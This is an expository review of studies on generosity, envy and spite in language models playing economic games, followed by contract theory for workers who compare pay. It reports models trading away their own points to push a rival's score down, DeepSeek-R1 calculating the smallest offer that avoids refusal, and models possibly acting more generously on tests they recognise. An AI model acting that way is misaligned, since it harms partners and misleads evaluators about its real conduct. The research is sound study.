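Models trained to reason at length before answering are often less generous, a pattern Li and Shirado call "calculated greed". In Lu and colleagues' games, the small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated, though they accepted offers in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as a dictator and most often offered a single rupee in the ultimatum game. In its written reasoning, it worked out how little it could offer without risking a refusal.

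Different companies' models differ in much more than reasoning, so the Phi 4 family is a better comparison. Microsoft built both reasoning versions on the same 14-billion-parameter model. In the first-person dictator game, the original model offered 54 percent and the reasoning versions offered 36 and 34 percent. As Player A, however, all three offered between 44 and 47 percent. Asking for a reason changed the average offer by at most about 6 percentage points in any of the ten models, so the decline seems to come from the additional training rather than from having to justify the answer.

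This comparison doesn't show where the original model's generosity came from. To find out, researchers would need to test the same model before and after its training on human judgements, using a format it can follow without that training.

Some reasoning models make generous offers. In Polachek and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all distinguished the ultimatum game from the dictator game, and on average they still offered significantly more in the ultimatum game than people did. These 2025 models are among the newest in any of the studies, but their successors may behave differently.

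A model that keeps the money as a dictator may still respond to unfairness in other situations. DeepSeek-R1 kept nearly everything when it divided the money itself, but in Wu and colleagues' experiment it was far more willing than people to pay to punish someone else for keeping slightly more than half.

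## Tests of envy in language models and how well they predict behaviour

Letting a model give up some of its own points to stop a rival from getting ahead is a better test of envy than the dictator game, where a model's offers reveal almost nothing about envy.

### Eight models and a rival

In *neuralFOMO*, Pungalia, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) gave this kind of choice to eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. They told each model that researchers were scoring language models out of 100 on speed, reasoning and other factors. The model could choose its own points on one factor, but its choice would also change another model's score.

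The model then picked one of four options from a payoff table. The study used three tables, shown below with the names Pungalia and colleagues gave them. Each pair lists the model's points first and the rival's second, and the lead is the model's points minus the rival's.

| Option | "Constant gap" | Lead | "Increasing gap" | Lead | "Decreasing gap" | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 7) | −2 | (5, 7) | −2 | (5, 9) | −4 |
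| B | (4, 2) | 2 | (4, 1) | 3 | (4, 1) | 3 |
| C | (1, −1) | 2 | (2, −2) | 4 | (1, −2) | 3 |
| D | (−3, −5) | 2 | (−1, −6) | 5 | (−3, −4) | 1 |

After the first choice, the researchers told the model that a named rival was ahead or behind by a marginal or significant amount, and offered it the chance to switch. They then told it which option the rival had picked and repeated the offer. The rival never played, because the researchers assigned its choice. With four cues and four rival choices, each pairing of a model with a rival took 16 conversations, for a total of 896 per table.

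### What one choice implies

Suppose a model takes B over A in the "constant gap" table. It gives up one point of its own and costs the rival five. With envy weight α and guilt weight β, the Fehr–Schmidt formula values A at 5 − 2α and B at 4 − 2β. The model prefers B if

4 − 2β > 5 − 2α, or α − β > 1/2

The average human weights are 0.467 for envy and 0.331 for guilt. They differ by only 0.136, so a person with those weights would take A. GPT-4o would also take A if the weights that Lu and colleagues fitted to its play in other games are right.

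A choice of B doesn't show whether α or β is responsible. An inequity-averse agent with α = 0.7 and β = 0.1 takes B, and so does an agent with α = 0.3 and β = −0.3, which gains utility from being ahead.

The cues could separate envy from a desire to be ahead, if the model bases its choice on its total score rather than on the points from that choice alone. Choosing B instead of A gives the model one point fewer but improves its position relative to the rival by four. If the model is far behind, B is worthwhile when its envy weight α is above 1/4. If it is far ahead, B only adds four points to its lead, so it should take B only if β is below −1/4. A person with the average weights would therefore take B when far behind and A when far ahead, whereas an agent that takes B in both cases wants to be ahead.

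### What the models chose

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B on every turn of the "constant gap" table, regardless of the cue or what the rival had done. By the calculation above, this looks more like a preference for being ahead than an aversion to being behind.

Other models made choices that no envy weight explains. Llama 4 Maverick started with C, switched to A when told it was behind, and later settled on B. Taking A when behind lets the rival pull further ahead. GPT-5-mini started with B, moved to C when it was behind, and then returned to B. C gives the same lead as B but three fewer points.

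Pungalia and colleagues present one of Qwen3's switches as a clear case of spite. After the rival made a hostile choice, Qwen3 moved from A to C, which lowered its own points from 5 to 1. Moving to B would have changed the gap with the rival just as much and lowered Qwen3's points only to 4. In this table, C is a best choice only for an agent that values a point taken from the rival exactly as much as a point of its own, and B and D would be equally good for that agent.

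The best evidence of envy comes from Llama in the "increasing gap" table. When Llama was behind, it moved from B to C and finally to D, where it lost one point and the rival lost six. In the last step, it gave up three points and improved its relative position by one, which requires an envy weight above 3. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that only a tenth of people have a weight that high.

However, Llama also ended on D in the "decreasing gap" table, and Pungalia and colleagues describe this choice as "pure envy". An envious agent would take B there, because B gives it 4 points and a lead of 3, while D leaves it with −3 points and a lead of 1. Llama explained that its rival would lose more points than it would, which is true of D but ignores what B offers. It seems at least as likely as envy that Llama compared the options badly, which may also be why it chose D in the "increasing gap" table.

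DeepSeek made a plainer mistake in a conversation that the study prints as an example of envy. It chose D and reasoned that −3 for itself and −4 for the rival would leave the rival one point ahead, when DeepSeek would actually be ahead. Grok-3-mini was the clearest non-envious case. It chose A throughout the "decreasing gap" table and called the effect on the rival's score irrelevant to its strategy.

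### Faults in the scores

Pungalia and colleagues summarise the choices with three scores, and one of them runs backwards. They describe the "self-first" score as a measure of how much a model prioritises its own points, but they calculate it as

(highest available own points − own points taken) / (highest − lowest available own points)

In the "constant gap" table, this gives 0 for A, which earns the model the most points, and 1 for D, which earns it the fewest. A model that always took as many points as it could would therefore score 0, and Llama's reported high score on self-interest means that it gave up more points than most models.

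The table names are also misleading. In the "constant gap" table, the gaps are −2, 2, 2 and 2, and moving from A to B reverses who is ahead. Pungalia and colleagues say that relative standing never changes in this table, so a model should take the most points. In the "increasing gap" table, the lead widens as the model's own points fall, although they say that earning more widens it.

These errors affect the paper's interpretation of Claude's "gap-focus" score, which fell from 1.0 in the "constant gap" table to about 0.6 in the "increasing gap" table, then returned to 1.0 in the third. The paper concludes that Claude cared less about relative gains when the stakes rose. But Claude chose B in all three tables. Its score fell because B offers the largest available lead in the other two tables but not in the "increasing gap" table.

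Mistral Small 3.2 also chose B consistently. Pungalia and colleagues call it cooperative, with "genuine prosocial preferences", but call Claude and DeepSeek "rigid competitors" for the same choice. They also report lower envy scores for Mistral, which is impossible if the choices were the same. They seem to base the distinction on the models' explanations, since Mistral talked about fairness, but A gives both sides more than B does. Their abstract instead describes Mistral as maximising its own gains, and Claude as pulling its rival down to equalise outcomes. Neither description fits, because B gives the chooser one point less than the maximum and puts it ahead of its rival.

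### Playing to win

A simpler explanation for choosing B is that the models thought they were in a contest. The prompt mentioned an evaluation of language models before it showed any payoffs, so a model could reasonably assume that someone would compare the scores and that it should choose the option that looks best in that comparison. If the evaluators subtract the average of the two scores from the model's own, A is worth 5 − 6 = −1 and B is worth 4 − 3 = 1, so a model with no envy would choose B. Claude defended its two-point lead as "reasonable in a competitive evaluation", which supports this reading.

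The researchers could run a removal test by telling the models that only their own points count. They could also ask "do you want to switch?" without a cue. Some models change their answers just because someone asks again, so without this control nobody can tell how many switches were responses to the rival.

The cue that a model is lagging "significantly" might also separate envy from a wish to win, because Pungalia and colleagues define it as being too far behind to catch up. Lowering the rival's score would then be useless to a model that only wants to win, but it would still narrow the gap for an envious one. But they don't compare the cues in this way, and they never told the models in the prompt that catching up was impossible.

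### The order of the options

The prompts that Pungalia and colleagues print always list the options in the same order, and B is always the one that gives up a single point to get ahead. A model that preferred the second option on a list would therefore choose B every time, even without envy.

An option's position can affect whether a model chooses it, even when the options are plain numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a measure of risk. Each model answered with a single token. For models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster could read the internal score behind each possible answer, so they could see how strong a preference was as well as what it was.

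The models almost always preferred higher returns with lower risk, and they ranked portfolios consistently across separate choices. But moving a portfolio to a different position could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals could change how strongly the model preferred one of them.

The order in which options are presented can reverse a model's weak preference but barely affects a strong one. Suppose a model's internal score for one option is 0.2 higher than for another, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.5. With standard random sampling, the model picks the higher-scoring option 67 percent of the time when it comes first and 43 percent of the time when it comes second. If the score difference before the bonus is 3 instead of 0.2, the figures are 97 and 92 percent.

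That is a problem for estimating α and β, because their size depends on the strength of the preferences, which was the least stable part of the results. The extra portfolio also has a close parallel in *neuralFOMO*. In the "constant gap" table, C and D give fewer points than B for the same lead, so they might make B look better by comparison. Buchanan and Foster studied attitudes to risk, and the effects could be smaller when the choice involves a rival. A researcher can easily check by shuffling the options and running the test again with only A and B.

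### What models report about themselves

In their other experiment, Pungalia and colleagues asked the same models to imagine working alongside another model. The seven scenes included ones where the colleague got credit for the model's work, became its boss or earned more. After each scene, the model rated its own envy, self-esteem and empathy from 1 to 5. Claude and Grok-3-mini had the highest envy ratings, at 0.714 and 0.710 on a scale up to 1. Llama was the most willing to collaborate.

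These self-reported ratings don't match the models' choices. Grok rated itself among the most envious but ignored its rival's points in the "decreasing gap" table. Llama played the most destructively, despite rating itself the most collaborative as a colleague.

The instructions also called for emotion, telling the models to be "authentic, not corporate" and not to deny the experience. A model that follows such instructions will describe feelings whether or not it has any tendency that would affect its choices. By contrast, models that Pungalia and colleagues questioned directly mostly denied any envy.

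The reported numbers are questionable. Envy ratings fell by an average of 2.17 points between the opening scene and the one where the model becomes a leader. Since the lowest possible rating is 1, the average in the opening scene must have been at least 3.17, even though everyone in that scene receives equal recognition. Pungalia and colleagues also say they divided the ratings by 5, which makes 0.2 the lowest possible value, yet they report a self-esteem score of 0.045.

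### Jealousy inside the model

If self-reports are unreliable, a researcher might look for envy in a model's internal activity instead. Shou and Guan (2026) tried this in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, using eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They studied social-comparison jealousy, which is roughly what other writers call envy, rather than romantic jealousy.

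Psychologists have linked jealousy to two conditions, which Shou and Guan call superiority (somebody else does better) and relevance (the activity matters to the person who does worse). For each condition, they used another language model to write 200 pairs of short stories that differed only in that respect. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next singer either sounds like a professional or forgets the words. They wrote similar pairs for jealousy itself and, as a placebo, for whether the events happened on a Tuesday or a Thursday.

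Shou and Guan calculated a direction for each concept from the model's internal activity on these pairs, much as Cook and colleagues calculated their control vectors. They removed the overlap between the directions for superiority, relevance and weekday. The directions distinguished unseen pairs with nearly perfect accuracy in the models' middle and later layers, though Shou and Guan had kept only the pairs that the model already judged correctly.

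To test whether the superiority and relevance directions affect the model's judgements of jealousy, the researchers had it rate the jealousy in new scenes from 1 to 5. In one scene, a baseball player stays on the bench while a teammate becomes the star pitcher. Adding either direction to the model's activity raised low ratings, and subtracting it lowered high ones. The weekday direction had almost no effect, so the changes weren't just caused by disturbing the model.

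Shou and Guan describe superiority as a trigger for jealousy and relevance as an amplifier. That fits the human ratings they cite, where envy of someone else's success was rated 2.1 in an unimportant area and 4.0 in an important one. But their statistical model can't show that one factor amplifies the other, because it is a weighted sum in which relevance adds the same amount whether or not anybody has done better.

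These experiments changed only how a model rated a described situation. A novelist can judge how jealous a character would be without feeling jealous or cheating a colleague, and a language model may do something similar. Shou and Guan suggest that developers could use the directions to catch a model "secretly harboring malicious envy". Their evidence doesn't establish this, because no model in the study made a choice that affected anyone's payoff. The obvious next experiment is to add the same directions while a model chooses between payoffs of (5, 7) and (4, 2), much as Cook and colleagues steered choices in the dictator game towards fairness.

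### From tests to games

A measured preference is useful to a developer mainly if it predicts what the model will do elsewhere. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested such predictions on three recent models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

Each model took fifteen choice tests, ten from earlier research and five new ones. In some, it chose how to divide money between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it chose whether to trade money for an environmental benefit, such as taking EU emission permits off the market.

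The same models also played three games, each lasting one to five rounds. In every round, the model and a partner each received 10 tokens and picked a number from 0 to 10. The partner was a simple program, and the prompt included the rule it followed.

- In the public goods game, contributing costs the player but benefits the pair.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their combined contributions fall below a threshold.
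- In the common-pool resource game, both draw on a shared stock that regrows but collapses if they take too much.

Choices also change an environmental total, which the prompt reports but which adds nothing to anyone's earnings.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

A model that contributes little may not care about its partner. It may also have failed to see that contributing now would pay off later. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences and mistakes together. If X is the model's total earnings, Y the partner's and E the environmental total, they assume that the model values an outcome at

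U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE

apart from a constant scale. Here m, q and v are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and their sizes add up to 1. The share a is how much of the money weight goes to the partner. A negative q means that the model likes inequality.

The probability of choosing a number x is then

P(x) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)·p_plan(x) + ω·p_now(x)] + ε/11

The term p_plan comes from a player who considers all the remaining rounds, perhaps giving later ones less weight, and p_now comes from one who considers only the current round. Both players usually, but not always, pick better options over worse ones, and may tend to repeat or avoid their last choice. The parameter ω is how often the model considers only the current round, and ε is how often it picks one of the eleven numbers at random.

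The fitting procedure gives more weight to parameter values that make the observed choices likely. It returns a range of plausible values for each parameter rather than a single best guess, because a low contribution may have several explanations.

The preference formula turns out to be a restricted version of Fehr and Schmidt's. Leaving out the environment, dividing by m and writing r for q/m gives

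U/m = X − (r − a)·max(Y − X, 0) − (r + a)·max(X − Y, 0)

The envy weight α is therefore r − a and the guilt weight β is r + a. Because a can't be negative, α can never exceed β. The formula can't describe a model that chooses (4, 2) over (5, 7) in *neuralFOMO*, since that choice requires α to exceed β by more than 1/2. It also can't describe a competitive model, with a positive α and a negative β. The procedure would probably set a to zero for such a model and treat what remained as selfishness or error. The study is therefore much better evidence about generosity than about envy.

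### The same models, less generous

Without any instruction about what to value, all three models looked generous in the tests. They gave the partner's money about as much weight as their own, so a was about one half, and they put almost no weight on equality. In Fehr–Schmidt terms, α was about −1/2 and β about 1/2, which describes an agent that maximises the total regardless of who gets it. In the games, a, α and β were all close to zero. The models also put less weight on the environment in the games than in the tests.

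Abels and colleagues then used the preferences from the tests to predict choices in the last round of each game, where poor planning can't explain a mismatch because there is nothing left to plan for. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than the tests predicted. In the public goods game, Muse and Qwen kept far more than their test answers implied.

The tests and games differ in other ways that could change what a model appears to value. The recipient in the tests does nothing, while the partner in the games is a program following a published rule, and a model may have little reason to be kind to a program. The tests also use emission permits, which are real and have a known purpose, whereas the games describe abstract environmental units.

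The drop from tests to games may also be partly due to the models recognising the tests, since ten of the fifteen come from published studies. Cook and colleagues found a similar drop when they disguised the dictator game, but Abels and colleagues didn't check whether the models recognised the tests. Disguising all fifteen would be a good way to find out.

### Telling a model what to value

The researchers also gave the models 24 personas, each describing what to care about, such as the model's own money, the partner's money, equality, inequality, the environment or some combination. Twenty-three had target weights that the researchers could compare with the fitted ones, and one gave no weight to anything.

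The models followed the broad instructions well. Across all the weights, the correlation between target and estimate was 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the tests. Finer differences between targets were often missing from the estimates. Personas with target money weights of one third and one half had almost the same estimated weights in the games, 0.47 and 0.48. An instruction to care only about the environment produced an environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

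These departures were at least partly systematic. The researchers fitted their model to three quarters of the scenarios and used it to predict choices in the rest. It predicted better when the fitted preferences could differ from the persona's intended ones, even compared with a version that kept the intended preferences and estimated only the mistakes. So a developer who writes "treat both sides equally" into a prompt gets a model that leans towards equal treatment, but how much weight it actually gives each side depends on the task.

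### What carries over

Preferences estimated in one game predicted choices in the others fairly well. Abels and colleagues fitted both preferences and mistakes in one game, then used them unchanged to predict choices in another. For most combinations, this was at least as accurate as assuming that the model followed its persona perfectly. It was modestly less accurate when predicting Qwen's play in the common-pool game and when using Muse's play in that game to predict the public goods game. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted play in the other two games, perhaps because that game combines a personal cost with a shared danger.

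This is encouraging, but the comparison made success easier in two ways. Each persona used the same wording in every game, so a model told to care only about its own money got the same reminder each time. The games also share a format, with tokens, a scripted partner and a number from 0 to 10. It is unknown how well the estimates would carry over to a negotiation by email or to a partner that adapts.

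The researchers also did not use preferences from the fifteen tests in the same persona-based prediction contest. Their evidence that games are the better guide comes from the last-round predictions and from how closely the fitted weights agree. By the second measure, games were clearly better for the weights on money and the environment, but the tests did about as well for concern about the partner's payoff.

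Abels and colleagues also wrote only one description of each game and one version of each persona, and they acknowledge that they don't know how much the estimates depend on the phrasing. Earlier studies that they review found that the order of the options and the way the question is asked can both change models' choices. A weight that carries over between games might therefore still change when someone rewords the prompt.

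## Optimal contracts for agents who compare pay

A principal that knew its agents' envy and guilt weights could use them to design the agents' pay. Economists have studied such contracts since the early 2000s and have found that a company can sometimes pay envious workers less.

### A bonus for effort nobody sees

Suppose Ada works on a project that succeeds with probability p = 0.8 if she makes an effort and q = 0.4 if she doesn't. Effort costs her 1. The company sees only whether the project succeeds, so it offers her a bonus B for success and nothing for failure.

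The bonus has to satisfy two conditions. The incentive constraint says that working must be worth at least as much to Ada as shirking:

pB − 1 ≥ qB, so B ≥ 1/(p − q) = 2.5

The participation constraint requires the job to be worth at least as much to her as her outside option, which is what she would get by turning it down. If the outside option is worth 0, the constraint is pB − 1 ≥ 0, so B ≥ 1.25.

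The incentive constraint is stricter, so the company offers 2.5. It expects to pay 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 for effort that costs Ada 1, and she keeps the other 1, which economists call a rent. The company could recover this rent by charging her a fee of 1 for the job, but then she would owe money whenever the project failed. Many models rule this out by assuming limited liability, meaning that pay can't fall below zero.

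### Adding a co-worker

Ben has an identical project and the same contract. His luck is independent of Ada's, and he works. Ada compares her pay with his, without accounting for either one's effort. Her envy weight α is 0.6 and her guilt weight β is 0.3.

Let s be Ada's chance of success. She is behind by B if she fails and Ben succeeds, which has probability (1 − s)p. She is ahead by B if she succeeds and he fails, which has probability s(1 − p). Before the cost of effort, her expected utility is

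sB − α(1 − s)pB − βs(1 − p)B

Effort raises s from q to p, which adds (p − q)B[1 + αp − β(1 − p)]. The smallest bonus that makes effort worthwhile is therefore

B = 1/{(p − q)[1 + αp − β(1 − p)]} = 1/(0.4 × 1.42) ≈ 1.76

Ada will work for less because success also keeps her pay from falling behind Ben's. Guilt about earning more than Ben weakens this incentive, but only when he fails. The company now expects to pay each worker 1.41 instead of 2.00.

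On a harder project, the effect of guilt can outweigh that of envy. If effort gave each worker only a 30 percent chance of success, the term in square brackets would be 1 + 0.18 − 0.21 = 0.97, and Ada would need a slightly larger bonus than a selfish worker on the same project.

The saving reduces Ada's rent, and so does her dislike of unequal pay. Only one of the two workers succeeds in 32 percent of cases, and the resulting pay gaps reduce her expected utility by (α + β)p(1 − p)B ≈ 0.254. That leaves her with 1.409 − 0.254 − 1 ≈ 0.155, whereas a selfish worker with the larger bonus would have 1.00.

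Ada still accepts the job if her outside option is worth 0. If another firm offers her something worth 1, the company can add a base wage to the bonus, which creates no gap because Ben gets it too. Ada needs a base wage of 0.845, which brings her expected pay to 2.25. A selfish worker with the same outside offer still costs 2.00. The company pays Ada the extra 0.25 to make up for what she loses from unequal outcomes. With these contracts, workers who compare pay are cheaper for the company than selfish workers if their outside option is worth less than about 0.75, and more expensive if it is worth more.

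### Paying the team

The company can avoid pay gaps by giving both workers a bonus T only if both projects succeed. If Ben works, Ada's effort raises the chance that both succeed by p(p − q) = 0.32, so T must be at least 3.125. Each worker gets the bonus 64 percent of the time, so the expected cost is 2.00 per worker, the same as for selfish workers. When Ada has an outside offer worth 1, this contract matches it exactly and saves the company the extra 0.25.

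In *Moral Hazard and Other‐Regarding Preferences*, Itoh (2004) worked out the best contract for two such workers when the company may base each one's pay on both results. With the numbers above and an outside option of 0, the contract pays Ada 1.51 if both succeed and 2.08 if only she does. This costs 1.30 per worker and leaves her no rent. Paying her only when she alone succeeds would motivate her at an expected cost of 0.65, but she would turn that contract down because the pay doesn't cover her effort.

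Itoh's general result depends on the same comparison as the square bracket. If β(1 − p) is larger than αp, guilt outweighs envy and the best contract is a team bonus. If it is smaller, the company should pay more for succeeding alone. Status-seekers, who have a negative β, cost the company even less. With β = −0.3, the individual bonus falls to about 1.62. Itoh notes that this is partly because the workers in the model can't help or sabotage each other.

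Ben's result gives no information about whether Ada worked, because their luck is independent. If both workers are selfish, the company loses nothing by ignoring his result when it sets her pay. But if they care even slightly about each other's pay, the best contract almost always depends on both results. Shared luck favours relative pay for selfish workers, but Itoh shows that a team bonus can still be best if guilt outweighs envy and the shared luck is small enough.

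### How fragile the saving is

The bonus of 1.76 works only if Ada knows what Ben earns, or guesses it correctly. If pay is secret and she stops comparing, effort raises her expected pay by 0.4 × 1.76 = 0.70, which is less than the effort costs her, so she shirks. She also shirks if the company has overestimated her envy. The team bonus of 3.125 doesn't depend on envy or on visible pay, so it is safer for a company that is unsure of the weights.

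The saving also depends on Ben working. If Ada expects him to shirk, she is less likely to fall behind, and the term in square brackets falls to 1.06. Effort then gains her only 0.75, so she shirks too. Ben reasons the same way, so "both shirk" is as stable as "both work", and both workers prefer it because each gets about 0.32 instead of 0.155. To make effort worthwhile whatever the other worker does, the company must raise the bonus to about 2.36. The expected cost is then 1.89 per worker, which removes most of the saving.

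The team bonus also has a second stable outcome, in which both workers shirk, but they are better off if both work (1.00 each, against 0.50), so they have no reason to settle on shirking.

*Inequity Aversion and Team Incentives* (Rey Biel, 2004) addresses this problem by considering only contracts that leave one stable outcome. In its model, output shows exactly who worked, and workers compare pay after subtracting the cost of effort. The company threatens to create a large gap between workers if anyone shirks.

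Suppose the weights are the same as before and effort costs each worker 1. The company pays each worker just over 0.4 if both work. If only one works, that worker gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If Ben works and Ada shirks, she gets 0 while he nets 1, so envy lowers her utility to −0.6. If she works too, there is no gap between them and she nets slightly more than 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so she prefers to work. If Ben shirks, working gives Ada a utility of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, compared with 0 for shirking, so she still prefers to work. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so both work.

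The company pays about 0.4 for effort that costs 1, and it never pays the 2. Rey Biel requires that the output could cover such a payment, so that the threat is credible. Both workers end up worse off than if neither had worked. They would leave if they could do so at no loss, but Rey Biel assumes that they can't. He suggests reading the payment as a bonus for an extra task, on top of a wage that already keeps people in the firm.

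### Whether effort counts in the comparison

Suppose Ada earns the same as Ben but knows that he worked and she didn't. They are level if she compares only pay, but if she also counts the cost of effort, she is ahead by 1, and her guilt weight makes this unpleasant. The table gives the company's expected cost per worker, assuming an outside option of 0 and the smallest bonus that makes each willing to work when the other does.

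| Contract | Selfish workers | Workers compare pay | Workers compare pay minus effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual bonus | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.59 |
| Team bonus | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.40 |

Counting effort in the comparison reverses the ranking of the two contracts. The team bonus becomes cheaper because a worker who shirks is always ahead of one who doesn't. The individual bonus becomes more expensive, mainly because a shirker who falls behind minds it less, knowing that the other had to work for the money.

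With a guilt weight of 0.5, the team bonus would cost only 1.00, the same as the cost of effort. Itoh shows that the company then does as well as if it could see effort directly. If workers compare only pay, the cheapest inequity-averse workers feel strong envy and no guilt, but if they also take effort into account, strong guilt can save the company the most.

The theory can't settle which comparison people make. Rey Biel cites an experiment by Manfred Königstein in which it depended on the context.

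### Comparing with the company

Ada may compare herself with the company instead of with Ben. Suppose a successful project is worth 10 to the company and Ada's bonus comes out of that. She is behind by 10 − 2B when the project succeeds, and level when it fails because nobody gets anything. Effort is worthwhile if

0.4 × [B − 0.6(10 − 2B)] ≥ 1, so B ≥ 8.5/2.2 ≈ 3.86

The same envy weight that cut the bonus from 2.5 to 1.76 now raises it to 3.86. Success puts Ada further behind the company, so she has less reason to want it. Itoh proves that whenever the worker earns less than the company from a success, more concern about the gap makes the contract more expensive. That concern can make the contract cheaper only if the worker is a status-seeker who earns more than the company.

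Englmaier and Wambach also study a worker who compares pay with the company's share, but they let profit x and effort take a whole range of values and allow the worker to dislike risk. Their worker values a wage w at

u(w) − c(e) − αG(x − 2w)

where u(w) is the value of the money, c(e) the cost of effort and G a penalty that grows faster and faster as the gap x − 2w between the two shares widens. The company has to balance steady pay, a reward for effort and a fair division. The best wage for each level of profit then satisfies

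u′(w) + 2αG′(x − 2w) = 1/(λ + μ·f_e/f)

Here u′ and G′ are the rates at which u and G change, and f_e/f measures how strongly a profit of x suggests high effort. The numbers λ and μ reflect how hard it is to meet the participation and incentive constraints.

If α is 0, profit matters only as evidence of effort. The wage can be almost any complicated function of profit, depending on the statistics of the project, which has long puzzled economists because real contracts tend to be simple. As α grows, the second term dominates unless the gap is close to zero, so the wage moves towards half of profit. Englmaier and Wambach offer this as a reason why so many contracts pay a fixed share. If a worker wants each extra unit of profit divided in the same proportion, the wage that satisfies them is linear in profit. This also holds if the fair share is a fixed fraction other than half.

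The formula also conflicts with Bengt Holmström's 1979 principle that a contract should use every measure that carries information about effort and no measure that doesn't. Suppose a change in exchange rates adds 100 to the company's profit. The gain carries no information about Ada's effort, so if she is selfish, she should get none of it. But if Ada compares her pay with the company's profit, she resents being left out, and the best contract gives her a share. The company may also do better to ignore a precise measure of her effort, because pay that tracked it closely could drift too far from profit.

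Englmaier and Wambach cite evidence from Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan that chief executives' pay varies as much with uninformative signals as with informative ones. This fits Englmaier and Wambach's model, but the same pattern would appear if executives influenced their own pay.

These results depend on workers comparing themselves with the company. Itoh cites sociologists who think people mostly compare themselves with others in similar jobs. Englmaier and Wambach instead cite a laboratory experiment by Gary Charness and Peter Kuhn, in which subjects cared more about how they compared with their employer than with other workers. If both comparisons matter, Ada's envy of Ben makes her cheaper to motivate, but her envy of the company makes her more expensive.

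### When envy only adds to the wage bill

In the example with Ben, the company gained because Ada had a rent to give up. Without limited liability, the company could take that rent even from a selfish worker through a fee, so it would pay only 1.00, the cost of effort. With individual bonuses, workers who compare pay would cost it 1.25, because it would have to cover their expected loss from unequal outcomes.

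Risk aversion makes this worse because it also makes a variable bonus less attractive than steady pay. Björn Bartling and Ferdinand von Siemens studied envious, risk-averse workers without limited liability in 2010. According to the summary by Caserta, Ferrante and Reito in *The art of envy manipulation*, the company pays these workers flat wages. Flat wages leave workers nothing to envy but also remove the reward for effort, so the company settles for the effort that is cheapest to obtain.

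Even under limited liability, workers' inequality aversion may not benefit the company. In *Output and Wages with Inequality Averse Agents*, Demougin, Fluet and Helm analyse a company with two tasks. It can verify effort in only one of them, so only the worker on the other task gets an incentive contract and earns a rent, which the co-worker resents. As both become more averse to inequality, the worker with the rent is paid less and makes less effort. The co-worker's effort may rise or fall, depending on how the two tasks interact, but total output always falls. The worker with the rent is always ahead in this model, whereas Itoh's workers are identical and take the same risks, so each is as likely to be ahead as behind.

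In Caserta and colleagues' model, less skilled workers envy the surplus of their more skilled coworkers. The company has to pay the less skilled workers extra to make up for their envy. That makes their contract more tempting to the skilled workers, so the company must also pay the skilled workers more to keep them in the harder job. Skilled workers can therefore gain from being envied and may find it worthwhile to provoke more envy, which always leaves the company worse off.

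### Promised bonuses and enforceable fines

All these contracts bind the company to pay what it promised. In *Fairness and Contract Design*, Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2007) tested whether a company could do better with a promise that nobody enforces. The figures here come from their 2005 working-paper version.

Students in Munich played principals and agents for ten rounds, anonymously and with a new partner each time, so nobody could build a reputation. The agent chose an effort e from 1 to 10. Each unit earned the principal 10 tokens, while the cost to the agent rose from 0 at e = 1 to 4 at e = 4, 10 at e = 7 and 20 at e = 10. The principal saw the effort and could offer one of these contracts:

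- An incentive contract paid a wage and set a required effort. The principal spent 10 on a checking technology that had a one-in-three chance of proving that the agent fell short, and the agent then paid a fine of up to 13.
- A trust contract paid a fixed wage and simply asked for effort.
- A bonus contract paid a wage and announced a bonus for good effort, but the principal was free to pay any amount afterwards, including nothing.

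If everyone is selfish, the incentive contract should earn the principal much more than the other two contracts. The expected fine is at most 13/3 ≈ 4.3, which is enough to enforce an effort of 4 and earns the principal 40 − 4 − 10 = 26. Under the other two contracts, agents should choose the minimum effort, which earns the principal 10.

When principals could choose only between incentive and trust contracts, the prediction was roughly right. Of 195 offers, 135 were incentive contracts, and their share exceeded 80 percent in the last three rounds. Under trust contracts, raising the wage by 10 tokens increased revenue by only about 4 tokens.

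The result reversed when principals could offer a bonus contract. They chose it in about 88 percent of 230 offers and never offered a trust contract. Effort generally averaged above 5 under the bonus contract, compared with between 2 and 3 under the incentive contract. Principals earned an average of 27 tokens from bonus contracts and lost 9 from incentive contracts. Agents also earned more from bonus contracts, 17.8 tokens compared with 14.4.

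Most principals paid a bonus. The average was 10.4 tokens, and each extra unit of effort raised it by about 2.9, which was more than the unit cost the agent at every step up to e = 7. The bonus that principals had announced hardly affected what they paid. The principal paid nothing in 34 of the 162 cases where an agent chose more than the minimum effort.

The gap between 27 and −9 makes enforceable incentives look worse than they are, because only 5 of the 28 incentive contracts in those sessions asked for an effort low enough for the fine to enforce. In the earlier sessions, principals earned 8.6 tokens from contracts that asked for an enforceable effort. That is still far below 27. It is also far below the predicted 26, partly because some agents rejected stingy offers or shirked when the fine should have deterred them.

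Fehr and colleagues explain the results with the Fehr–Schmidt formula, assuming that 40 percent of people are fair enough to equalise payoffs and the rest are selfish. A fair principal who has paid a wage w chooses the bonus b that makes both payoffs equal:

10e − w − b = w + b − c(e), so b = [10e + c(e)]/2 − w

A selfish agent knows there is a 40 percent chance of meeting such a principal. Going from e = 6 to e = 7 costs 2 and raises the expected bonus by 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Going from 7 to 8 costs 3 and raises it by only 2.6, so selfish agents choose 7. Fair agents choose only 2, since they would hate to work hard for a principal who then paid nothing. The average effort is 5, close to what the students chose.

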